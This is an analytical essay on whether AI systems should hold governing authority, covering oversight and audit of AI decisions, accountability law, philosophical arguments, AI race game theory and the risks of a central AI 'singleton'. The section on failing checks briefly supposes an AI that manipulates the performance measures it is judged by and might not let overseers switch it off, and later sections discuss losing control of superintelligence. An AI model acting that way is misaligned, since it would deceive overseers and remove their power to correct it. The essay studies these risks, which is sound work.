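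MASAI used a cautious version of referral. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent scans with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and it also gave the radiologists advice. Radiologists still read every scan and made the diagnosis, while the AI decided how many of them read each one. Under full referral, the official would see only difficult cases and might lose her sense of what an ordinary case looks like, so an office might send her some routine claims for practice.

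AI already makes some narrow decisions alone. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, an autonomous system for detecting eye disease caught 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of patients without the disease, with no specialist checking its results on the spot. But people may not notice when such a system works badly. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff saw one alert at a time, so they couldn't easily discover this. When an AI decides alone, people can contribute more by auditing its whole record than by glancing at each decision.

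That kind of audit needs many similar decisions with measurable results. Clinics, benefits offices and national border systems that check millions of travelers have these, but a parliament deciding whether to go to war does not. An AI might still give the parliament useful advice, but none of these experiments can show whether it would make that decision better than people.

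## Who answers for an AI system's decisions, and does competence give a right to decide?

Even if an audit shows that an AI system decides benefit claims more accurately than officials do, that doesn't settle who should answer to the people whose claims the system gets wrong, or whether its better record gives it any right to decide. Economists have mostly studied accountability in governments run by people, where it is a reason to keep power local.

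### The power to remove a government

Voters in a town can vote out the town council, but they rarely decide who governs the country. *Accountability and decentralisation in government* (Seabright, 1996) models this difference. Good policy requires effort from politicians, which in the model means any sacrifice of their own preferences for the voters' sake, such as giving up a wasteful pet project. Voters can't see this effort. They know how well off they are but couldn't prove it in court, so a constitution can't reward or punish politicians by results. It can only let voters re-elect or remove a government.

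A local government stays in office if its own locality is satisfied. A central government needs to satisfy only *K* of the country's *N* localities, so extra effort in one locality helps it only if that locality decides the election. Seabright measures the central government's accountability to a locality by the probability that the locality decides the election. This probability is the government's chance of re-election when the locality is satisfied minus its chance when the locality is not.

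Suppose a central government needs the support of a majority of localities to be re-elected, and each locality is satisfied half the time, independently of the others. With three localities, each one decides the outcome half the time. With nine, each does so 27% of the time, and with 101, 8%. This weakens the central government's incentive to work for any one locality. National politicians may value their jobs more than local ones do, which offsets some of the effect. But with nine localities and no spillovers, re-election would have to be worth about 3.7 times as much to national politicians as to local ones before they worked as hard for each locality as a local government would.

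Unlike Oates's argument for local choice, this one holds even if every town wants the same thing, because a central government can neglect one town and still win an election with the support of the rest. Spillovers favor central control, because a government that controls every town's policy can win votes in one town for what it does in another. A constitution can take spillovers into account, since they are often easier to verify than welfare. Seabright's example is EU merger control, where the choice between Brussels and a national regulator depends on how much of the merging firms' turnover comes from outside their home state.

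The threat of removal can discipline an AI system only through the people who train, own or instruct it, because the software itself has no office to lose. A town that buys its own permit-checking software can cancel the contract. But if the vendor has a hundred customers of the same size, cancelling removes only 1% of its revenue, which may not be enough to make it change the product. If the national government bought the software for everyone, the town can't cancel.

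### A center that serves one district

The two-district example gives an idea of how much this could matter. In the case with strong spillovers (*κ* = 0.4), the residents of district 1 give parks a weight of 0.1 and those of district 2 a weight of 0.3. Suppose one district controls the center and uses it only for its own residents, while everyone pays the same tax. A controlling district with weight *m* builds 2*m*(1 − *κ*) units of parks in its own district and 2*mκ* in the other. The factor of 2 appears because the neighbors pay half the cost.

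If district 1 is in control, it builds 0.12 units at home and 0.08 in district 2, and total welfare is −1.106. If district 2 is in control, it builds 0.36 at home and 0.24 in district 1, and total welfare is −1.052. If each district is equally likely to be in control, average welfare is −1.079, worse than the −1.066 the districts get by deciding separately, so the center's power to deal with spillovers no longer makes up for its bias.

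Control by district 2 produces a higher total than local choice but leaves district 1 worse off. Its residents would have chosen a tax of about 0.06 and now pay 0.30. Their welfare falls by 0.160, about as much as if everyone had lost 15% of their income under local choice.

People choosing between the arrangements usually won't know whom a center will serve. The table compares local choice with a center that serves both districts and a center that serves only one, with either district equally likely to be the one served. Both kinds of center can vary the parks but charge everyone the same tax. The last column shows how likely a center must be to serve only one district for its advantage over local choice to disappear entirely.

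| Spillovers (*κ*) | Local choice | Center serves both | Center serves one | Chance that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.989 | −0.983 | −1.160 | 3% |
| 0.3 | −1.024 | −0.993 | −1.106 | 27% |
| 0.4 | −1.066 | −0.999 | −1.079 | 84% |

With moderate spillovers, local choice is better if there is even a 3% chance that the center is captured. With strong spillovers, central choice is better unless capture is very likely, partly because whoever controls the center also cares a lot about the parks next door. At *κ* = 0.4, the capture probability above which local choice is better drops to 63% if district 1 would be the one to take over.

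An AI center could serve the wrong people in more ways than a human center could. The developer chooses what to train it for, the owner can replace or update it, and officials write its instructions. Any of them could make it favor one district, on purpose or by accident. Residents of district 1 would notice a tax of 0.30, but they might never learn that someone had set the weight on their welfare to zero.

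### Transparency, answerability and sanctions

The political scientist Mark Bovens divides accountability into three parts, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies them to AI. Transparency means outsiders can see what a decider did and why. Answerability means a forum, such as a court or a parliament, can make the decider justify it. Sanctions are the consequences the forum can impose for bad performance.

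Central banks show how several checks can work together when experts hold power. Elected politicians give up control of interest rates because they would be tempted to overstimulate the economy. In return, the banks publish minutes, their governors testify before legislatures, and politicians choose the next governor. Rost points out that these checks are largely independent. A bank may explain itself badly, but its governor still has to testify and can be replaced. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target without understanding the bank's models.

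In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence before the Wisconsin Supreme Court because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending. The developer treated the formula as a trade secret. The court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score may inform a sentence but not determine it, and that judges must receive written warnings about the software's limits.

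Transparency was the weakest part here, because Loomis could check the facts that went into his score but not how the software weighed them. The judge was still answerable, having to give independent reasons for the sentence, which a higher court reviewed. Sanctions were also possible for the judge, since an appeal court can reverse a judge's decision and voters can remove a judge from office, but the case imposed none on the developer. Rost reads the warnings as the court's admission that it had not solved the problem. The warnings also depend on judges being able to tell when to disregard a score, and the experiments on human review give limited support for that.

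Albania's AI "minister", Diella, is the hardest case to test because it is still unclear what it does. In February, Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reported that Diella was still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. In November, 24 Orë's *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi* reported that Prime Minister Edi Rama was aiming for public procurement done entirely with AI. Within days, he presented a new procurement model in which people keep making the decisions. The same day, Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reported that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon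 join Diella.

The economy minister also described AI in procurement as a goal for "autumn of next year" in an undated Media and Information Agency notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. None of these accounts describes Diella awarding a contract.

So far, Albanians have only the government's promise that Diella's decisions will be auditable. It is clearer who answers for those decisions. Euronews Albania's *Rama* reports that Rama has said Diella, as a minister, is his responsibility. Voters can remove him, but an election covers everything his government has done, so even a badly run tender system might lose him few votes.

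More parties share responsibility for the software itself. Albania's information-society agency, AKSHI, built the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). When the actor Anila Bisha sued over the use of her face and voice, she named the cabinet, the agency, a private company and Rama as defendants. The government rejects her claim. Someone who lost a tender because of Diella might also have to work out which of several parties was responsible.

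Prosecutors have separately accused senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for kickbacks. IntelliNews notes that nobody had been indicted by August and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Still, a court put officials under house arrest during the investigation. Nobody could do anything comparable to software, so if Diella ever evaluated bids, investigators would have to find out who had set its criteria.

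### European rules on automated decisions

European law tries to make sure that a person can step in. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law allows it with safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

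The word "solely" could have let a lender avoid this rule by having a clerk sign whatever the software recommended. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The court was in effect looking at real as well as formal authority. In 2025 it ruled that a woman refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The GDPR doesn't cover criminal sentencing, but a similar procedure would have helped Loomis.

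In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for people who build and use "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. When a system identifies people at a distance, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Organizations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority.

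These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, or from August 2, 2027, for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028.

### Does knowing more make you the boss?

The philosopher David Estlund argues that being right more often doesn't give anyone authority over others, and he calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon may know better than you do which operation you need, but still needs your consent. The same argument would be a reason to let a person overrule an AI system that makes fewer mistakes in deciding benefits claims. Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but he thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable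 people could accept, and reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are. An AI system's good record wouldn't settle that disagreement, because people first have to agree on which mistakes are worse, as in the Wisconsin bail trial.

Jason Brennan, who argues for giving more political power to people who know more, can ask Estlund's question about voters too. Badly informed voters also impose their choices on other people, and it isn't obvious what makes them the boss. Estlund replies that equal voting doesn't require anyone to accept a disputed ranking of who is wiser. I find this convincing as an argument against a general right of AI systems to rule, but less convincing as an argument against letting them decide in a narrow job with an agreed aim, such as detecting eye disease.

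The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave results much more weight. He held that an authority is legitimate for someone if she would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying it than by deciding for herself. The benefits official in the earlier example already has reason to pay valid claims and reject the others, and she would decide more claims correctly by always following the AI than by treating its output as advice. Raz's test therefore favors obeying the AI unless she can tell which cases it gets wrong.

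This kind of authority may cover one subject and not another, and it may bind most people but not someone who knows better. Raz also excluded matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. Choosing a spouse is probably one of them, and some people would add choosing a town's priorities. The test is also hard to apply to rare decisions, which leave no track record to judge.

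Philip Pettit objects to unchecked power even when the ruler has a perfect record. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Pettit calls this domination, and thinks a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control of it equally. By that standard, a benevolent AI system would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. So would a company that could change the system's instructions whenever it liked.

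Any group of neighbors could overpower one person if they chose to, so critics may reply that unused power is everywhere. But laws and police restrain the neighbors, and it is harder to know whether anything similar could restrain an AI system much more capable than the people overseeing it.

### When the checks fail together

Rost argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption of "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those who are governed have roughly similar minds. Citizens can assess a justification only if they can follow it, use Raz's test only if they can judge an authority's record, and contest a decision only if they can tell when something has gone wrong. If the decider is far more capable than its overseers, they may lose all of these abilities at once.

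If three independent checks each miss 20% of bad decisions, a bad decision gets past all three 0.8% of the time. But when all three depend on one oversight body's ability to judge the decision, and that ability fails 20% of the time, a bad decision gets through 20% of the time. That is 25 times as often, even though each check's own miss rate is still 20%.

Central banks are closer to the first case, but Rost expects an AI system far more capable than its overseers to be closer to the second. Published reasoning and testimony would help little if nobody could follow them. Legislators might still have the power to switch the system off, but they would have to know when to do so, and the system would have to let them. Its track record could also mislead them, because a system that understands the performance measures better than they do can influence those measures.

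Rost distinguishes opacity, where the reasoning is hidden, from incomprehensibility, where people couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access. COMPAS was only opaque, since its developer could have published the formula. Better tools for studying AI systems could reduce opacity. Rost expects a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible, but concedes that if it were only opaque, the problem of public justification would become a technical one.

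I think Rost somewhat understates how well people can judge decisions by their results. Voters don't need to understand traffic engineering to notice that their commute has become longer, and finding a good answer is often harder than recognizing one. Other AI systems could also help check, though their shared errors would make them less independent than they looked. Neither kind of checking works well for decisions whose effects are rare, slow or hard to trace to a cause.

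Rost's argument also complicates Seabright's case for local power. A small town can cancel its contract for an AI system but may have nobody who can tell whether it should. A national agency can hire specialists to test the system, but any one town has little influence over the agency. A town might get some of both advantages by keeping the right to cancel and sharing the cost of auditors with its neighbors.

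An obvious objection to Rost is that the argument is circular. The standards come from democratic theory, which requires that citizens be able to understand and contest what their rulers do, so a superintelligent system is bound to fail them if it is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost's first answer is that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails the one for legitimacy. The second answer is to be open about the standards and ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the AI system or with the theory.

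The varied results don't really answer the objection. All human institutions satisfy the assumption of comparable minds to some degree, so we can't infer from them how a system defined as violating it would fare under the standards. Being open about the standards is the better answer, but it leads to a more modest conclusion. Rost has shown that such a system can't be shown to be legitimate under existing theories, but not that it would be illegitimate. Someone who judges governments purely by outcomes could accept the argument and reject the standards.

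But even that person needs some way to find out the outcomes. This part of the argument doesn't depend on democratic values, and it applies in a milder form to any agency that can't evaluate the software it uses. Rost suggests limiting an AI authority to areas where people can assess its results without following its reasoning.

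## Do global coordination problems justify a central AI authority?

An authority set up to prevent disasters would be especially hard to judge by its results, because a disaster it prevented would look just like one that was never going to happen. But preventing disasters is the best-known job proposed for an AI system with worldwide power. The proposal applies the spillover test to its most extreme case. If one state's mistake could ruin every other state, only a worldwide body would include everyone at risk.

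### The argument for a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives his single top-level decision-maker two powers. It can stop any threat to its own supremacy, and it can control the main features of its territory, such as taxes. He lists four problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve:

- Arms races, which are expensive even in peacetime and could end in extinction.
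- A race to colonize space, which could burn up resources that everyone might have shared.
- Extreme inequality, if one state or small group gains a decisive technology, such as superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and uses it against everyone else.
- Harmful evolutionary pressures, if competition rewards ways of life that nobody would choose.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom adds the danger that mass destruction might become easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial, but a "black ball" would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, many people eventually would.

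Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

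Some scholars want governments to watch their citizens much more closely, but Torres (2019) argues in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* that the technologies spreading destructive power are also undermining states' ability to enforce the law. Torres sees only one plausible escape, a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence.

The full case for a central AI authority needs five claims:

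1. Some dangers are both global and grave.
2. Independent states cannot handle them.
3. A single authority could.
4. That authority must be an AI system.
5. The gains from having it exceed the risks.

### How global and how grave?

The claim about danger is easiest to support for arms races. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race to superintelligence would add a new danger to the old ones of losing the race or starting a war. Whoever built the superintelligence might lose control of it, which would threaten their rivals as much as themselves.

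The evidence for other dangers is thinner. Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or hacking. He also worries that rules designed for extreme cases turn out badly. The lack of evidence for such a trend is only mildly reassuring, since a black ball could arrive without one. But it is a reason not to give up much freedom now to guard against a danger nobody has identified.

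A space race and harmful evolutionary pressures are even more remote. Someone who fears an arms race could reasonably refuse to give any authority power over the other two problems.

### Would states race anyway?

Whether states can restrain themselves depends on the payoffs they face. Suppose two rivals can each pause or race toward superintelligence. If both pause, each keeps a position worth 100. If only one races, it wins a dominant position worth 130 and leaves the other with 60. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 95 on average. Any race also carries some chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

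With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 100, 100 | 54, 117 |
| A races | 117, 54 | 85.5, 85.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. With a 30% chance of catastrophe, the payoffs change:

| | B pauses | B races |
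|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 100, 100 | 42, 91 |
| A races | 91, 42 | 66.5, 66.5 |

Once the chance of catastrophe passes about 23%, the race between the two states becomes what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each state would race only if it feared that the other would.

The two games require different institutions. Barrett (1999) explains that states in a single-round prisoner's dilemma need an enforcement mechanism to sustain the better outcome. In the 10% example, a penalty of more than 31.5 for racing would make each state pause whatever its rival did. In the 30% example, the states need no penalty, but A must be at least 73% sure that B will pause. If the chance of catastrophe were 50%, A would need to be only 33% sure. Inspectors could give A that confidence.

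A graver danger can therefore make cooperation easier, so the gravity of the dangers is weaker evidence that states can't handle them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result with a fuller model, in which one state may be ahead and nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. If states think losing control would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less, they may face an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. If they fear it too little, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a stable pause is limited now but growing as fear of losing control grows.

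These results depend on how much risk states perceive. If state A believes the chance of catastrophe is 30% but state B believes it is 5%, B will race whatever A does. A will expect this and race too. Rendall and colleagues warn that even responsible governments are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious government may decide for everybody.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested behavior in a game of this kind. Unsafe development earned a player more points in every round, whatever the other player did. Over the whole race, two safe players could expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players could expect 68 each if no disaster wiped out their winnings. So playing safe was better for both only if the risk of disaster was above about 13%. In the experiment, falling behind drove players to take risks, so a state that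 is losing may be the hardest to restrain.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic about AI. It argues that no global authority can enforce compliance, and that strict rules in one country may push development into less cautious ones. Thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but no pause followed. After decades of effort, states have achieved only limited nuclear disarmament, but Bostrom also notes that only nine of them have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties. States have not solved the coordination problem, but this is far from proof that they can't.

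### Which shared problems need enforcement?

A global public good benefits every country, and nobody can exclude a country from it. In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett sorts these goods by whose effort matters. Suppose three countries contribute 1, 5 and 10 units of effort. The result is 16 if it depends on total effort, 10 if it depends on the best single effort, and 1 if it depends on the weakest contributor. Barrett also treats mutual restraint and agreement on common standards as separate problems. All but one of the examples below come from Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

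| What the result depends on | Example | Need for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Little, since one capable state gains enough to act alone |
| Weakest contributor | Eradicating polio | Some, since most states need help but one refusal can spoil the result |
| Total effort | Limiting climate change | Great, since each state gains by leaving the work to others |
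| Mutual restraint | Not racing to superintelligence | Great in a prisoner's dilemma, little in an assurance game |
| A common standard | Coordinating international time | Very little, since nobody gains by being out of step |

Barrett's later work supports this division. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), he found that states generally struggle to enforce agreements but coordinate fairly easily.

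AI safety involves several of these problems. Research on controlling AI is close to a best-single-effort problem. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so a state that learned how to keep control would have reason to share the method. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

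Applying those methods everywhere is a weakest-contributor problem. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls this the "barrel effect", because a gap in one country's rules could put the whole world at risk. If 200 states could each build something catastrophic, and each had an independent 99% chance of keeping it under control, the chance that all of them would succeed is only 13%, compared with 98% if only two states could build it. Roussel and colleagues model two states because computing power and talent are so concentrated. But better algorithms may eventually let many more groups build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would make the case for worldwide enforcement much stronger.

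### Could a single authority solve them?

Bostrom writes that with effective global governance, the solution to an arms race "becomes trivial", since the authority could forbid it. This is true almost by definition, because he defines a singleton, his term for such an authority, partly by its power over such matters. But to create one, states would first have to solve an even harder coordination problem, since a government that won't admit foreign inspectors is unlikely to accept a foreign ruler.

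One state could impose a central AI authority on the rest, but only if its rivals didn't stop it first. Rendall and colleagues raise this objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to build superintelligence first and then oversee an international safety regime. The plan seems to assume that China would not start a war to prevent this. States would race to control an AI authority created this way, even though it was meant to end the race between them.

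Even if a single authority would work, it need not have general power. Bostrom's argument covers only the gravest coordination problems, and he says the authority need not be able to make states cooperate on many other issues. Coeckelbergh (2024), in *The case for global governance of AI*, considers an argument modeled on Thomas Hobbes's claim that people without a ruler would live in misery and fear. By analogy, nations without a global authority would race each other into disaster. Coeckelbergh supports global governance but thinks councils, agreements and specialized agencies can provide it without a world government, as they do in aviation and nuclear energy.

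*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows how far such rules could go without an AI ruler. Under its proposed treaty, governments would halt work on superintelligence and track down existing AI chips. The paper accepts that this raises a worry about authoritarian power, but argues that the present course carries a far greater risk of it. The first three claims therefore support, at most, enforceable global rules. Whether treaties and bargaining can work well enough is a separate question.

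### Why would the authority have to be an AI system?

Bostrom doesn't claim that a singleton must be an AI, since a human world government could be one too. He also says that powerful multilateral institutions or one dominant country could provide the governance that a vulnerable world needs. Torres's supersingleton does require AI. One might give four main reasons for preferring an AI system.

Speed is one argument for a central AI authority. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast from Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that without an agreement to slow down, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely". Legislatures would struggle to keep up. But people can often approve a rule in advance, let software apply it in seconds and review the results afterward. For example, software could block an order for the DNA of a listed virus without having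 any power to decide which viruses are listed. An AI system with wider discretion would help mainly with dangers that no rule had anticipated. Rendall and colleagues also warn that fast automated decisions can make a crisis worse by leaving leaders less time to think.

An AI system might also be more impartial than a human ruler, since it has no home country or relatives to favor, but somebody has to choose its aims. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, and training on human data can pass on human biases. Rival states would trust a system to be impartial only if they agreed on its aims and could check that it pursued them. If they could agree on that much, they might be able to agree on a treaty instead.

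The need for credible commitments is a better reason for a central AI authority. A government can promise to disarm and then change its mind, or lose power to a party that never made the promise. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, perhaps because a system could carry out an agreement whatever later leaders wanted. However, a commitment is binding only to the extent that nobody can reverse it, and if nobody can reverse what the system does, nobody can correct its mistakes. States could limit this danger by binding themselves on one narrow matter, such as destroying certain weapons, and they would not need an AI system that governs them to do that.

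The case for AI is strongest in surveillance, because no human police force could watch everyone. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. He estimates that if this cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. In his description, AI does the watching, and human officers review whatever it flags and decide what to do. AI would therefore have much of the real authority without needing the formal right to rule, because officers would see only what it flagged.

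Torres could reply that human governments will be too weak to run such a system. That may be right if new weapons help attackers much more than AI helps the police. But governments could use many of the tools that a supersingleton would use, so Torres would also have to explain why those tools would be enough for an AI ruler but not for a government, or for several governments working together. Speed may be part of the answer, but only for some dangers. As it stands, the claim that the authority must be an AI system is the weakest of the five.

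### How safe would the authority have to be?

Bostrom himself raises the main objection to singletons, that if one goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, rivals can overtake it or intervene, and better-run countries can serve as a model for reform. None of these remedies exists under a bad singleton, and surveillance and other security technology might make a bad singleton permanent. A good singleton could reduce this danger by keeping many different societies within it, but a bad one would have no reason to do so.

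A simple calculation shows how much of this risk might be worth taking. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe without the authority, *r* the chance of catastrophe under a good authority, and *b* the chance that the authority turns out bad. Count a good future as 1, and count both a catastrophe and a bad authority as 0. Without the authority, the expected value is 1 − *q*. With it, the expected value is (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*), because the authority must turn out good and the world must also avoid catastrophe. The authority is worth having only if

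*b* < (*q* − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

If *q* is 0.20 and *r* is 0.02, the limit is 0.18/0.98, or about 18%. If *q* is 0.05 and *r* stays the same, the limit is about 3%. Roughly, the chance that the authority goes bad has to be smaller than the risk it removes.

Nobody knows the real value of *b*, but an AI authority could go wrong in at least two ways: people could lose control of it, or whoever controlled it could use it to dominate everyone else. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing to superintelligence at 15% in their model, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If a superintelligent authority carried that risk, plus a 5% chance of misuse if it stayed under control, *b* would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.95, or 19%, just above the limit. A careful project should be safer than a race, but if most of the original 20% risk comes from superintelligence itself, building a superintelligence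 to reduce that risk would mean facing the same danger earlier.

### What the calculation leaves out

The threshold is sensitive to what the calculation counts and compares. Each row below changes one assumption in the example where *q* is 0.20 and *r* is 0.02.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable chance of a bad authority |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18% |
| Another remedy could cut the risk of catastrophe to 8% | 6% |
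| A catastrophe destroys 30% of the future's value | 5% |
| A bad authority destroys only half of the future's value | 38% |
| A bad authority is as bad as a good future is good | 9% |

Other remedies matter most, because a central AI authority should be compared with the best alternative. So *q* should be the risk that would remain even with the best achievable treaties, inspections and safety research. Partial measures count too, and Bostrom suggests starting with some of them, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials and screening the people who work with them.

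Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, a disaster that killed 15% of humanity would count as devastation, but the survivors could rebuild. Humanity could not recover from a permanent bad singleton, so treating the two as equally bad makes the authority look better than it should. The calculation also leaves out the risk of war while the authority is being created and any value people place on governing themselves, as well as benefits such as less crime and lower military spending.

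Finally, the calculation compares only building the authority now with never building it. Suppose *b* is 15% today, but ten years of research would reduce it to 5%. Suppose also that the 20% risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over 50 years, so that waiting ten years carries about a 4% risk of catastrophe. Never building the authority is then worth 0.80 and building it now is worth 0.83, so building it now passes the test. But waiting ten years and then building it is worth 0.89.

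Waiting looks much worse if the danger is close. If the whole 20% risk fell within the next ten years, waiting would be worth at most 0.80, and building now would be better. Bostrom argues against relying on a last-minute response, because international agreements can take decades while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to act. He suggests that states could build a surveillance system in advance, leave it mostly unused, and require several independent parties to consent before anyone could switch it on. He admits that this too would carry a risk of totalitarianism. Waiting also has the advantage that people can change course at any time before the catastrophe, whereas they may never get the chance to undo a bad singleton.

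## Can communities solve shared problems without a central AI authority?

The amount of risk worth accepting from a central AI authority depends on how well the other remedies work. Some, such as a bargain between two towns, need no central power. Others need a government that can tax, a treaty with penalties or an international body.

### Bargaining over harm

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the two sides of a spillover can often settle it themselves. Suppose an upstream town's sewage does 100 of harm to a town downstream, and treating it would cost 60. If the law allows the pollution, the downstream town can pay its neighbor 80 to treat the sewage, and each ends up 20 better off. If the downstream town has a legal right to clean water, the upstream town treats the sewage because that costs less than compensating its neighbor. The river ends up clean in both cases, and the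 law only determines who pays.

This assumes that bargaining is free. The deal creates a gain of 40, so if surveys, lawyers and meetings cost 50, the towns won't make it. If they cost 5, the towns go ahead and share the remaining 35. Coase knew that bargaining is usually expensive, and when it is, the law's starting point matters a great deal. With bargaining costs of 50, the river stays dirty if the law allows pollution but is clean if the law forbids it.

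Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI could eliminate most of these costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of other agents at once. A family whose child has asthma might charge diesel trucks a high price to use their street. A delivery company's agent would then pay the price or choose another route. If a neighbor in labor needed to reach the hospital, the other agents would lower their prices to clear the road.

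Krier offers this partly as an answer to people who think advanced AI needs a central authority to control it. He argues that communities will need less direction from above if AI makes it easier for them to coordinate.

### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

Some obstacles to a deal have little to do with how much time and effort negotiation takes. If 100 towns must all accept a plan for a river, and each is independently 99% likely to agree, the chance that they all agree is only 37%. Better agents might raise each town's chance to 99.9% and the overall chance to 90%, but any town that knows its consent is essential can still hold out for more money.

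Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could form a bargaining club. Each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine the entries into one offer that pays everyone the same amount. Krier argues that nobody would then gain by exaggerating. This is true for most members, but the one whose entry sets the price can gain. If three homeowners would accept 10, 20 and 30, the club has to ask for 30 each. The third could claim 40 instead, and if the developer is willing to pay 150 in total, the deal would still go through and she would receive 40.

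Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim and make anyone who blocks a project compensate those who lose out. These measures could work, but somebody needs the power to collect the money.

Even two towns can fail to agree if neither knows what the deal is worth to the other. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. In the river example, suppose the harm and the cost of treatment are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each town knows only its own figure. Treatment is worthwhile half the time. Under the best procedure, the towns reach a deal only when the harm exceeds the cost by at least 25, which happens 28% of the time. They still get 84% of the possible gains, because the deals they miss are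 the least valuable ones. The loss comes from the towns bluffing about their figures, so it would remain even if AI eliminated the expense of bargaining.

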